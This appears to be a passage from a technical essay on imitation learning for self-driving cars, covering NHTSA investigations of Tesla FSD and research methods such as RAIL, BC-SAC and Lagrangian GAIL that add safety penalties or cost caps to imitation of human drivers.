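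Copying could explain some of this. People sometimes cross a double yellow line to get round a parked van. When Shroff argued for the network, he showed Musk a car crossing lane lines as it wove between rubbish bins and fallen cones, and presented this as an advantage over rigid rules. But a network that learns from drivers who break a rule for good reason may also break it when there is no reason to.

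At least some of the cars in the red-light reports had come to a complete stop and then set off while the light was still red. Few people do that on purpose. The network may have learned the wrong cue from careful drivers. In recordings, a driver at a red light usually sets off at about the same time as the cars alongside, so a network could learn to set off when they do, even if they are in a turning lane with its own green light. The ALVINN network made a similar mistake when it learned to steer by the ditch. If that happened in the Tesla cars, imitation would be responsible even though nobody had demonstrated anything dangerous, and deleting clips of bad driving wouldn't help.

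Faulty perception is just as plausible. Some complaints allege that the car's display showed the wrong signal, which suggests that the system misread the light. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. An awkward signal layout or a map error would explain this cluster better than a general tendency in FSD to run red lights.

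The turn-only lanes are also weak evidence of imitation, because this fault can occur without a human example to copy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, from 2023, describes FSD changing out of certain turn-only lanes to continue straight ahead when Tesla was still using the older software. PE25012 covers all versions of FSD, and its public summary doesn't separate the incidents by version.

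NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the data needed to tell these explanations apart. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), dated 3 December, requests the software version for every incident. For each crash, it also requests a timeline of how the system classified the signals and lane markings, whether this conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. If the timeline shows that the system classified a red light as green, perception failed. If the system detected the red light and planned to go anyway, the fault lies in how it chooses its path, and someone would still have to examine the training clips to find out whether it learned this from human drivers.

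By the time of that letter, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. According to NHTSA (2026), Tesla asked for more time in January 2026 because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Electrek (2026) reports that a second extension moved the deadline for crash data, including video, to 9 March. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own tests and its changes to the software. In October 2026, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the red-light and wrong-lane incidents among Tesla's regulatory problems. There is no public sign that NHTSA has closed the case or moved it to the next stage.

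Even when Tesla has answered, outsiders may learn little. NHTSA is separately investigating how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in that file were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with federal crash records.

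The visibility investigation has a clearer cause. NHTSA counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and has upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the more serious stage. NHTSA (2026) reports that in additional crashes it found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A penalty for driving into other vehicles wouldn't help much on the road if the car doesn't detect them.

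### Speed in school zones

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA opened a file, DP26010, on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. The agency estimates that the fleet has 1,000 vehicles. The evidence is three video links, and NHTSA counts four incidents, none with a crash or injury. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that a decision is due around 21 January 2027.

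Human drivers speed so often that imitation is an obvious possible cause. The cars may equally have failed to recognise that the zone was active, which can depend on a flashing light or the time of day. Or Tesla may allow the speeding by design. In *Article 39*, the company asks European regulators to let the supervised version of FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

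Tesla supports that request with 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which FSD was over the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median of the traffic around it. This test compares the car with other drivers, so a car that copies their speeding does well. There may be good reasons to keep up with traffic on a fast road, but they are much weaker outside a school. The study covers a different product on a different continent, so it can't establish what happened in the videos. The videos alone can't show whether the cars had recognised the school zone.

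### Tesla's safety figures

A system could copy some bad habits and still crash less often than people do, and Tesla claims that FSD crashes less often. *Article 39* uses North American data to compare FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features on. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD, depending on the type of road, and minor ones were 48% to 59% less frequent. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests at junctions, crossings and similar places in six European cities, and reports no safety-critical events.

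Tesla is fairly open about the limits of the fleet comparison and describes the results as observational associations rather than causal estimates. The comparison doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and drivers may choose to switch FSD on when the road is easy. It also measures FSD together with a person who can take over, and Tesla credits that person with part of the result. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often the network would crash on its own, which matters more for a robotaxi.

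Tesla's claims in the US have drawn sharper criticism. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter from Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asking NHTSA to examine them. The senators, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, object that Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags went off with federal figures for a broader class of crashes, and compared its fairly new cars with the much older average American car. The comparison in *Article 39* avoids the second problem because both groups are Teslas.

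The senators' other main objection is that Tesla leaves out some crashes that happen just after a driver takes over. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD swerves into the wrong lane and the driver takes over but crashes six seconds later, Tesla's method would not count the crash against FSD.

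### Choosing clips or adding a safety term

Grading clips changes what the network imitates, so the training objective doesn't need a term to counteract imitation. Suppose 30% of clips contain something dangerous, and graders reject 95% of those while keeping all the safe ones. Out of every 1,000 clips, 700 safe and 15 dangerous clips remain, and a network that imitated them faithfully would drive dangerously about 2% of the time instead of 30%. Tesla wouldn't have to choose a penalty weight or define a penalty for every kind of bad driving that a person can recognise on sight.

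If the graders see nothing wrong with the behaviour, they reject none of those clips and the share stays at 30%. Asking for a five-star Uber driver has this problem. Passengers give five stars for a smooth, prompt ride, and few would deduct a star from a driver who rolled through an empty junction at walking pace or kept up with traffic slightly over the limit. The standard probably removes tailgating and harsh braking but leaves in the habits that graders share with the drivers.

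By Elluswamy's figure, graders who insisted on a full stop would throw away 199 of every 200 clips at stop signs. The remaining clips might also be unusual, since people are more likely to stop fully when someone is crossing. The network would then see very few examples of stopping at an empty junction, where it most needs them. Selecting for good drivers can also worsen drift, as it would have with ALVINN, because good drivers make fewer mistakes and so show fewer recoveries. Tesla says it also trains FSD on edge cases and critical situations, which should help if those clips include recoveries from mistakes.

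In *Article 39*, Tesla describes the car's handling of traffic rules and collision avoidance as "natural emergent properties" of learning from people. Tesla doesn't mention a penalty for danger or reinforcement learning when it describes that learning, so it is unclear whether it uses either in training.

For stop signs, a penalty would be easy to write: 1 if the car crosses the line without having stopped, and 0 otherwise. Someone still has to decide that a full stop matters, as the regulators did, but the penalty then applies at every junction where the car detects the sign, however few drivers stop there. Driving researchers have added a penalty for collisions to imitation learning, but that would do much less to reduce rolling stops, because nearly all of them end without a collision.

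## Collision penalties added to imitation of human driving

Researchers who add a penalty when training a system to imitate human driving have mostly penalised crashes. In 2019 a group based mainly at Stanford University did this for simulated motorway traffic, and in 2022 the driverless-taxi company Waymo did it for city driving. Newer systems combine imitation and penalties in much the same way.

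Both models crashed less in simulation than models trained by imitation alone, at least in difficult traffic. The human drivers they learned from almost never crashed, so the penalties mostly removed accidents caused by the models drifting from the demonstrated driving. The penalties did little to discourage habits like tailgating, which usually doesn't end in a collision.

### RAIL: penalties in simulated motorway traffic

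In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) wanted to simulate realistic traffic for testing self-driving cars. They started from a version of GAIL in which one policy drives many cars at once, but its cars collided, left the road and braked hard too often to resemble human traffic.

Their method, Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (RAIL), solves

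$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D(s,a)] + r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{1}_U(s,a)].$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ are averages over what the human drivers do and what the policy does. $D$ is the discriminator, which here outputs a score instead of a probability. Training raises the score for the drivers' situation-action pairs and lowers it for the policy's, so the first two terms measure how far the policy's behavior is from the drivers'. $U$ is the set of pairs the designer wants to rule out, $\mathbf{1}_U$ is 1 for those pairs and 0 for all others, and $r$ is the size of the penalty.

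Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty. One applies only when the event happens, and the other also grows as the car gets close to it.

| Behaviour | Penalty at the event | Growing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | $R$ on contact | the same |
| Leaving the road | $R$ from 10 cm beyond the edge | starts half a metre inside the edge and rises to $R$ |
| Hard braking | $R/2$ from a deceleration of 3 m/s² | starts at 2 m/s² and rises to $R/2$ at 3 m/s² |

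If a car does several of these at once, only the largest penalty applies. The growing version leaves the collision penalty unchanged, so a car closing in on the one ahead gets no collision penalty until they collide.

Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, expected the growing penalty to work better because a small penalty given half a metre from the road's edge comes sooner after the driving mistake. A car may leave the road because of a steering movement a second or two earlier. If the penalty comes only at the end, it is hard to tell during training which of the many preceding actions caused the failure, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

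A hand-written penalty can easily go wrong, as the one for hard braking shows. The simulator takes ten steps per second, so 0.3 seconds of hard braking incurs a penalty of $1.5R$, which is larger than the penalty for one step of contact with another car. If a run ended at the first contact, a policy could receive a higher reward by crashing than by making an emergency stop.

The driving data came from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) project, which recorded 45 minutes of traffic on about 640 metres of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. The group trained on the first 15 minutes and tested on the remaining 30. In each test, the policy took control of 100 cars for 20 seconds while the other cars followed their recorded paths.

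With either penalty, cars collided less, spent less time off the road and braked hard less often than with the same method without penalties. Both papers show these rates only as bar charts, without stating the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The growing penalty clearly reduced hard braking and time off the road, the two behaviours it began to penalise before they happened.

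The penalties also made the cars drive more like the recorded people. Errors in position, speed and place within the lane all fell, and the number of lane changes and the gaps between cars moved closer to the human figures. The motorway drivers rarely did what RAIL penalised, so the penalty and the imitation objective mostly favoured the same behaviour. In the kitchen example, the person carried the knife blade-first, so a penalty could only make the robot resemble the person less.

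That also helps explain why a very large penalty did no visible harm. After trying values up to 5,000, the group settled on $R = 2000$ for the penalty at the event and $R = 1000$ for the growing penalty. In the 2020 paper they describe rescaling the discriminator's rewards to a typical size of about 1. If they added the penalty after rescaling, one collision could offset the imitation reward from about 2,000 ordinary steps, and a 20-second run has only 200.

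### What the convergence proof covers

Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that training still converges when the designer rules out the behaviours in $U$. Of all the policies that never enter $U$, it converges to the one whose occupancy measure is closest to the drivers' in squared difference. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function, that the discriminator is optimal in every round and that each policy update improves the objective.

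If the drivers never enter $U$, the policy can reproduce their behaviour, except for differences between drivers, which a single shared policy averages out. If they sometimes do, training would in theory remove that dangerous behaviour from the policy, even though people demonstrated it. The group didn't expect to need this, noting that the demonstrations normally satisfy the constraint because the recorded cars don't drive off the road.

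The proof does not guarantee that the trained cars are safe. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that its assumptions may not hold exactly in practice. It also assumes that some policy can avoid $U$ altogether, which is doubtful on a crowded motorway where another car may cause the crash. A policy that satisfies the constraint is safe only in the respects the designer listed.

Another difference is that the theorem bans the behaviours in $U$, while the algorithm gives them a finite penalty. This difference may be small with RAIL's discriminator, because the method uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. In the kitchen example, let $d$ be the distance between blade-first and handle-first. Choosing handle-first on an extra 1% of trips adds $0.01d$ to the imitation gap and reduces the penalty by $0.01w$.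 If $w$ is larger than $d$, the robot always chooses handle-first, and if $w$ is smaller, its behaviour doesn't change. With the KL divergences, by contrast, some of the danger remained at every finite weight.

### Letting training choose the weights

In *Human-like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried another way of adding a penalty, using AIRL to teach a simulated car to change lanes. The car received 15 points for completing the change and 0.3 for moving sideways. It lost 30 points for a crash and 1 for entering another car's safety margin.

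Simply adding these points to the reward, as RAIL does, helped only marginally in the experiments. The new version therefore feeds the points into the last layer of the discriminator and lets training choose the weight of each. Lane changes succeeded 95.5% of the time with GAIL, 99% with AIRL and 100% with the new version. The total score, which also covered comfort and efficiency, rose from 17.6 with AIRL to 22.1 with the new version, compared with 24.2 for the expert. Because the added points also rewarded success, the comparison can't show how much the safety terms contributed.

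Learning the weights saves the designer from choosing them, but it is risky when the expert drives dangerously. If recorded drivers entered other cars' safety margins more often than the policy did, training would push the discriminator to treat this as a sign of the expert, and the policy would gain reward for cutting in. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because their expert was a program that checked each lane change against a safety threshold.

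### BC-SAC: a critic that learns from danger

At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined behavioural cloning with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that trains two networks. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward that the car can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In their method, BC-SAC, the actor maximises

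$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

The entropy bonus $\mathcal{H}$ encourages varied choices. The last term is ordinary cloning on the recorded driving $\mathcal{D}$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The cloning term affects only the actor, while the critic learns from the reward alone. Lu and colleagues alternated between the two parts of the objective, with eight updates from the reward for every update from cloning.

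The reward has two parts, both zero when the car is well clear of danger:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\, 0), \qquad R_{\text{off-road}} = \mathrm{clip}(-1 - e,\, -2,\, 0).$$

Here $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle and $e$ is how far the car is beyond the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is still on the road. "Clip" keeps the result between −2 and 0. A car 40 centimetres from another vehicle loses 0.6 at each step. A car at the edge of the road loses 1, and a car a metre or more beyond it loses 2. So, unlike in RAIL, the penalty for nearing another vehicle grows as the car gets closer.

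The cloning term averages only over recorded situations, so it gives no guidance if the car drifts towards a parked lorry, into a position no recorded driver was in. But the simulated car reaches that position during training, and the critic can learn from the shrinking distance that carrying on leads to a loss. Cloning and the reward both guide the actor where recordings are plentiful, but it has to rely mostly on the reward where there are none.

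### Results on easy and difficult scenes

The data covered over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the difficult ones, Lu and colleagues used a classifier that predicted whether Waymo's planning software would have a collision or near-miss if it drove the segment in simulation. People had labelled about 86,000 examples to train this classifier. They then built separate training and test sets from the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of segments. During the tests, other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the simulated car did.

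There were three baselines. One was plain cloning. The second was MGAIL, a variant of GAIL that makes use of a model of how the car moves. The third was SAC with the same safety reward but no imitation. All the methods did best when they trained on the hardest 10% of segments, which gave these results, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, full test set | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
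|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure is a segment in which the car collides or leaves the road at least once. The difficult sets and the full test set come from different periods, so failures aren't always higher on the hardest 10% than on the full set. The distances are for the full set.

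The paper's headline result is that BC-SAC reduced safety events on the hardest scenes by over 38% compared with MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods. Compared with plain cloning, the reduction was 55% on the hardest 1% of scenes and 23% on the full test set, which fits the idea that the reward matters most where demonstrations are rare. The results when both methods trained only on the hardest 1% also fit this idea. With so little data, cloning failed on 6.85% of the full test set and BC-SAC failed on 3.38%.

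The safety reward helped in difficult traffic, but on the full test set BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL, which uses imitation alone. That difference is within the variation between training runs.

BC-SAC also covered less distance than the imitation methods, so it may be safer partly because it drives more cautiously. The problem is much worse for SAC, whose reward does not encourage progress. SAC swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the distance, yet it still failed most often on the full test set. In one example, it slowed down in a junction and a car hit it from behind.

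Lu and colleagues also varied the reward, using a tenth of the data from the hardest 10%. A penalty that grew with proximity led to fewer safety events than one applied only when the event occurred. Giving collisions and leaving the road similar weights worked better than favouring either one, and a safety margin helped as long as it was small. They found the fewest failures when neither imitation nor the reward dominated. A small reward for progress got the car much further along its route with little loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe. They had to find the balance by trial and error, which they name as a limitation.

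### Driving research in 2025 and 2026

Imitation is still the usual starting point. *DriveMLP* (2026) calls it the dominant approach to learned driving because it scales well to large collections of human driving. Newer systems add practice in simulation to make up for imitation's weaknesses, and some now practise with camera images instead of a simplified map.

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned recorded traffic into photorealistic simulations in which a car could take a different path from the original driver. They first trained a policy on 2,000 hours of human driving, then trained it further in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense, risky traffic, alternating between reinforcement learning and more imitation. They penalised the car for hitting moving or fixed obstacles and for departing too far from the human driver's path or direction.

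In tests on 337 further scenes, the model trained with only imitation in the last stage had a collision ratio of 0.229, meaning it collided in about 77 scenes. With only reinforcement learning, the ratio fell to 0.143, or about 48 scenes, but the car strayed 45% further from the human path. Four reinforcement learning steps for every imitation step gave the lowest ratio, 0.089, or about 30 scenes. Eight steps to one gave 0.125.

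They also removed the penalties one at a time. Without the penalty for hitting moving obstacles, the ratio rose to 0.238, no better than imitation alone, although the car still practised in the simulator and received the other three penalties. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the collision penalty and that practice alone would not have produced it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' comparison also supports this, since both their methods included practice in the simulator but only one included the penalties.

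Later systems differ mainly in what they penalise and how they divide the work between imitation and reinforcement learning. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a policy that first learns from recorded driving and then practises in the CARLA driving simulator. Minor faults reduce its reward for progress along the route, and a collision or a red-light or stop-sign violation ends the run with a large penalty. *AXE* (2026) uses a similar sequence with real driving logs and ends a run when the car collides, leaves the road or crosses a boundary. *PerlAD* (2026) uses imitation to choose the car's path and reinforcement learning to choose its speed. The car can still pick up people's steering habits, but their speeding influences it less directly.

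### Crashes that no driver demonstrated

In Waymo's tests, cloning failed in 3.64% of ten-second segments, or about once every four and a half minutes of driving. Even ordinary drivers fail far less often, so almost none of these failures can be copies of crashes in the recordings. They must come from drift, from mistakes about what mattered in the scene, or from the simulation itself. Even BC-SAC failed about once every six minutes.

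Lu and colleagues categorised 40 of the remaining failures from each method. With MGAIL, the car had a small sideways collision in 16 of them and left the road in eight. With BC-SAC, these numbers fell to eight and two. They suggest that an imitator without a penalty isn't sensitive to a slight collision during otherwise realistic driving. Scraping a car and passing ten centimetres from it score almost the same on a measure of resemblance.

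A policy that imitates safe driving can also crash because the driver could see more than it can. A driver may slow down for a child behind a van, but if the car's sensors can't detect the child, the policy learns from a recording that doesn't show why the driver slowed down. *IGDrivSim* (2024) tests this problem by limiting what the simulated car observes. Adding a reinforcement learning term with a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for cloning, improved the safety measures.

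There are two partial exceptions. Some of the motorway drivers did brake hard, so RAIL's braking penalty discouraged something people had demonstrated, though hard braking is often a response to danger rather than the cause of it. BC-SAC penalises passing within a metre of parked cars, which the San Francisco drivers presumably did quite often. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the drivers did this or whether BC-SAC did it less, so the experiment doesn't show how well the penalty countered a demonstrated habit.

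### Tailgating and speeding

A car driving four metres behind another at 50 km/h has about 0.3 seconds to react. Neither RAIL nor BC-SAC penalises this, because RAIL's penalty starts at contact and BC-SAC's at one metre, whatever the speed. They also don't penalise speeding, as long as the car stays on the road and away from other vehicles.

A collision penalty could still, in principle, discourage tailgating. If following too closely sometimes led to a crash in training, the critic would learn to predict the penalty and the actor would learn to keep a greater distance. Two features of BC-SAC make this unlikely. First, Lu and colleagues multiply future rewards by 0.92 for each step of delay. If the simulator runs at the same 15 steps per second as the data, a collision two seconds away counts for only 8% as much as an immediate one. Second, the car in front brakes only when it braked in the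 recording, where the human tailgater did not crash.

Replayed traffic may even reinforce speeding. The car behind repeats its recorded movements, so if the simulated car drives more slowly than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it. Both being hit and hitting something count as collisions. In Lu and colleagues' sample, 15 of BC-SAC's 40 failures involved a replayed car hitting the simulated car after the simulated car had departed from the recording, compared with six for MGAIL. Gao and colleagues' training objective explicitly encourages the car to accelerate when a collision threatens from behind. In dense traffic, a policy trained this way can avoid collision penalties by keeping up with the recorded driver, even if that driver was speeding.

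Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who developed RAIL, had already reported a similar oddity in their 2020 paper. A rule-based driver that should never collide crashed about as often as a GAIL policy. They suspect this happened because the surrounding cars could not fully react. RAIL reduces the problem by letting the policy drive 100 cars at once, because those cars respond to one another.

A penalty for departing from the human path makes it harder for the car to unlearn bad driving it has copied. Two of the four penalties in Gao and colleagues' system are of this kind. If the recorded driver squeezed past a cyclist, a car that gave the cyclist much more room could lose reward. The penalty reduces drift and keeps the car away from positions where the simulated images become unreliable, but it relies on the human having taken a safe path.

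A designer could easily add a penalty for tailgating, because the policies in the 2020 paper already receive the time gap to the car ahead as an input. The penalty could apply whenever the gap falls below one second. Unlike a collision penalty, it would conflict directly with imitating drivers who tailgate. CLEAR's penalty for stop-sign violations could work the same way against the rolling stops that Tesla's staff found in their data.

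Removing tailgating would have defeated RAIL's purpose, because a simulator for testing self-driving cars needs traffic that includes people's bad driving. In the same 2020 paper, the group simulated aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating drivers on an oval track. They wanted to recognise each driver's style from a short recording and continue it faithfully. The best method did this for 30 seconds with less error in speed and position than the alternatives.

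## Learning a safe policy from an unsafe expert under a cost cap

RAIL's penalty mostly discouraged behavior that the demonstrations already avoided. When the expert is often dangerous, the penalty discourages behavior that imitation rewards, and a penalty weight fixed in advance may be far too small or too large. Under a cost cap, training adjusts the weight until the policy is no more dangerous than the designer allows.

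Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset*, added a cost cap to GAIL to learn policies for a range of safety limits from one set of demonstrations. These limits can be stricter than the expert's own behaviour. An expert is unsafe here if their average cost is above the cap, which could describe a reckless driver or a fairly careful one whose recordings are used to train a vehicle that must meet stricter rules.

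### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical description of a task with a separate safety limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the situations, the actions, the reward and the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. The constrained version adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ on its expected total:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

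In imitation learning nobody has written down the reward, so closeness to the expert replaces it:

$$\min_\pi\; D(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

If the expert is already under the cap, perfect imitation satisfies the constraint, so the cap has no effect. If the expert is over the cap, the best policy is normally exactly at the cap, because reducing the danger further would make the policy resemble the expert less than it could.

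Training can't easily search only among policies that meet the cap, because it has to run a policy to find out how much danger it causes. The standard solution is to turn the constraint into a penalty with a variable weight $\lambda$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and solve

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; D(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the cap, the bracket is positive, so increasing $\lambda$ raises the penalty without limit. If the policy is under the cap, the bracket is negative, so the maximum is at $\lambda = 0$ and the penalty is zero. The best policy is therefore the one closest to the expert among those that meet the cap.

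### One round of Lagrangian GAIL

Cheng and colleagues call their method Lagrangian GAIL, or LGAIL. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, write out its objective. With $D$ as the discriminator's estimate that a pair came from the expert, it is equivalent to

$$\min_\pi \max_{D,\,\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-D(s,a))] + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big) - \beta H(\pi).$$

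The first two terms are plain GAIL, and the last is the optional entropy bonus. One round of training goes like this:

1. The current policy runs in the simulator, which records the situations, the actions and the cost.
2. The discriminator trains on the new data and the demonstrations, as in GAIL.
3. The policy takes a small step towards more imitation reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
4. The multiplier changes according to how far the measured cost $\hat{J}_c$ was from the cap: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$.

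Here $\eta$ is the step size. The penalty multiplier rises after a round in which danger exceeds the cap and falls after a round below it, but never drops below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward danger.

Shao and colleagues developed a closely related method, which they describe in more detail. They train one network to predict future imitation reward and another to predict future cost. Because the multiplier changes every round, a single network that predicted the combined total would be out of date each time. Separate predictions can be recombined using the new multiplier.

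### A 1% cap in the kitchen

The person in the kitchen example carries the knife blade-first in 30% of the demonstrations. Suppose the designer caps this at 1% for the robot and measures resemblance with KL(agent, expert). The robot's odds of carrying it blade-first are then the expert's odds times $e^{-\lambda}$, so the multiplier that puts the robot exactly at the cap is

$$\lambda = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = -0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75.$$

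For the person who is dangerous 90% of the time, the first term becomes $+2.20$ and the multiplier becomes 6.8. The designer doesn't have to know which of the two experts made the recordings, because the update rule raises the multiplier until the measured danger falls to 1%. A fixed weight can't suit both experts. At 3.75, the imitator of the 90% expert would still carry the knife blade-first on 17.5% of trips. At 6.8, the imitator of the 30% expert would carry it that way on only 0.05% of trips, which is safer than the designer asked for and further from the demonstrations.

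GAIL's discriminator gives a different result. With the reward $-\ln(1-D)$, which Shao and colleagues use, and no entropy bonus, the imitation reward for a pair is $\ln\big((p_E + p_A)/p_A\big)$, where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are the pair's probabilities under the expert and the agent. If the expert acts dangerously 30% of the time and the robot is at the 1% cap, the dangerous act earns the robot $\ln(0.31/0.01) = 3.43$ and the safe act earns $\ln(1.69/0.99) = 0.53$. The multiplier has to cancel the difference of 2.9.

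| Expert dangerous | Multiplier at a 1% cap, KL(agent, expert) | Multiplier at a 1% cap, GAIL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| 99.5% | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| 100% | no finite value | 4.6 |

The bottom row favours LGAIL. Under KL(agent, expert), no penalty could make the robot turn the knife round if the person never did. The reward from GAIL's discriminator is finite as long as the robot still does the dangerous act occasionally, so a moderate multiplier is enough. The robot must still discover the safe act by trial and error, since nobody has shown it.

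### Slow and oscillating multipliers

The multiplier takes time to reach these values. Suppose it starts at 0 with a step size of 1, and the policy adapts fully to it in every round. With the 30% expert and KL(agent, expert), the danger is 30% in the first round, which raises the multiplier to 0.29. The danger then falls to 24%, and the second round raises the multiplier to 0.52. Progress slows as the excess over the cap shrinks, and it takes about 70 rounds to reduce the danger to 2%.

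A larger step is faster but can overshoot. With a step size of 10 and the 90% expert, the first update takes the multiplier from 0 to 8.9, above the required 6.8. It then comes down slowly, because a robot can be 89 percentage points above a 1% cap but never more than one point below it. Each round lowers the multiplier by at most 0.1, so it takes more than 20 rounds to fall to 6.8. Until then, the robot is safer than necessary and imitates the expert less well than it could.

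Real policies adapt only partly in each round, and this delay makes the multiplier swing back and forth. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the cap, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the cap, and the cost then keeps falling. By the time the multiplier has fallen enough for imitation to dominate again, it is too low to stop the cost from rising again.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) identifies the usual multiplier update as *integral control*, which responds only to the accumulated past error. The paper proposes a PID controller instead, which also responds to the current error and to how fast it is changing. In a test with a simulated walking robot, this damped the oscillations and kept the cost to its limit. The test used ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward. In LGAIL, the discriminator constantly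 changes the reward, which probably makes the multiplier harder to keep steady.

### LGAIL against plain GAIL

Cheng and colleagues report that LGAIL was effective in experiments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI in which a robot must reach a goal or press the right button without entering dangerous areas. Shao and colleagues also tested it there as a baseline for their own methods, on two tasks with each of three robots, Point, Car and Doggo. Every step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and pressing the wrong button counts as unsafe in the button tasks. Each method learned from ten demonstrations per task.

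Shao and colleagues trained the experts by reinforcement learning under a cost constraint, so the experts were not especially unsafe, but they still had between 45 and 197 unsafe steps per run, depending on the task. The researchers set LGAIL's cap at 90% of the lowest cost among the expert's runs. Every demonstration therefore exceeded the cap, though the average expert exceeded it only moderately.

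| Task | Expert's cost per run | Cost above the expert's, GAIL | Cost above the expert's, LGAIL | Return, GAIL | Return, LGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, goal | 45.2 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 74% | 72% |
| Car, button | 196.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 61% | 59% |
| Point, goal | 51.1 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 95% | 95% |
| Point, button | 93.5 | 15.4 | 3.5 | 73% | 69% |
| Doggo, goal | 57.9 | 15.0 | 0 | 45% | 25% |
| Doggo, button | 181.7 | 11.7 | 0 | 41% | 14% |

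The return is the true task reward as a percentage of the expert's. Neither method had access to this reward during training. Plain GAIL was more dangerous than the expert in all six tasks, and LGAIL reduced this excess danger in five of them.

But LGAIL exceeded its cost cap in at least four tasks. In the goal task with the car, the cap can't have been higher than 90% of the expert's average, or about 41 unsafe steps, and LGAIL averaged about 52. With Doggo, LGAIL took no more unsafe steps than the expert, but it also did much less of the task, especially with the buttons.

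Plain cloning did surprisingly well, even though it ignores cost. It had no more excess cost than LGAIL in four of the six tasks, and in Doggo's button task it also got 35% of the expert's return, compared with LGAIL's 14%. This is partly because the table measures cost relative to the expert's cost, which a good copy matches by definition. Cloning would lose this advantage if the cap were a tenth of the expert's cost.

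Shao and colleagues found a much larger effect in a different simulator, where they penalised a running robot, the "half-cheetah", for excessively large movements. The expert's cost was 547. GAIL exceeded it by 392, cloning by 393 and LGAIL by only 1. However, LGAIL earned 52% of the expert's return, compared with 95% for GAIL.

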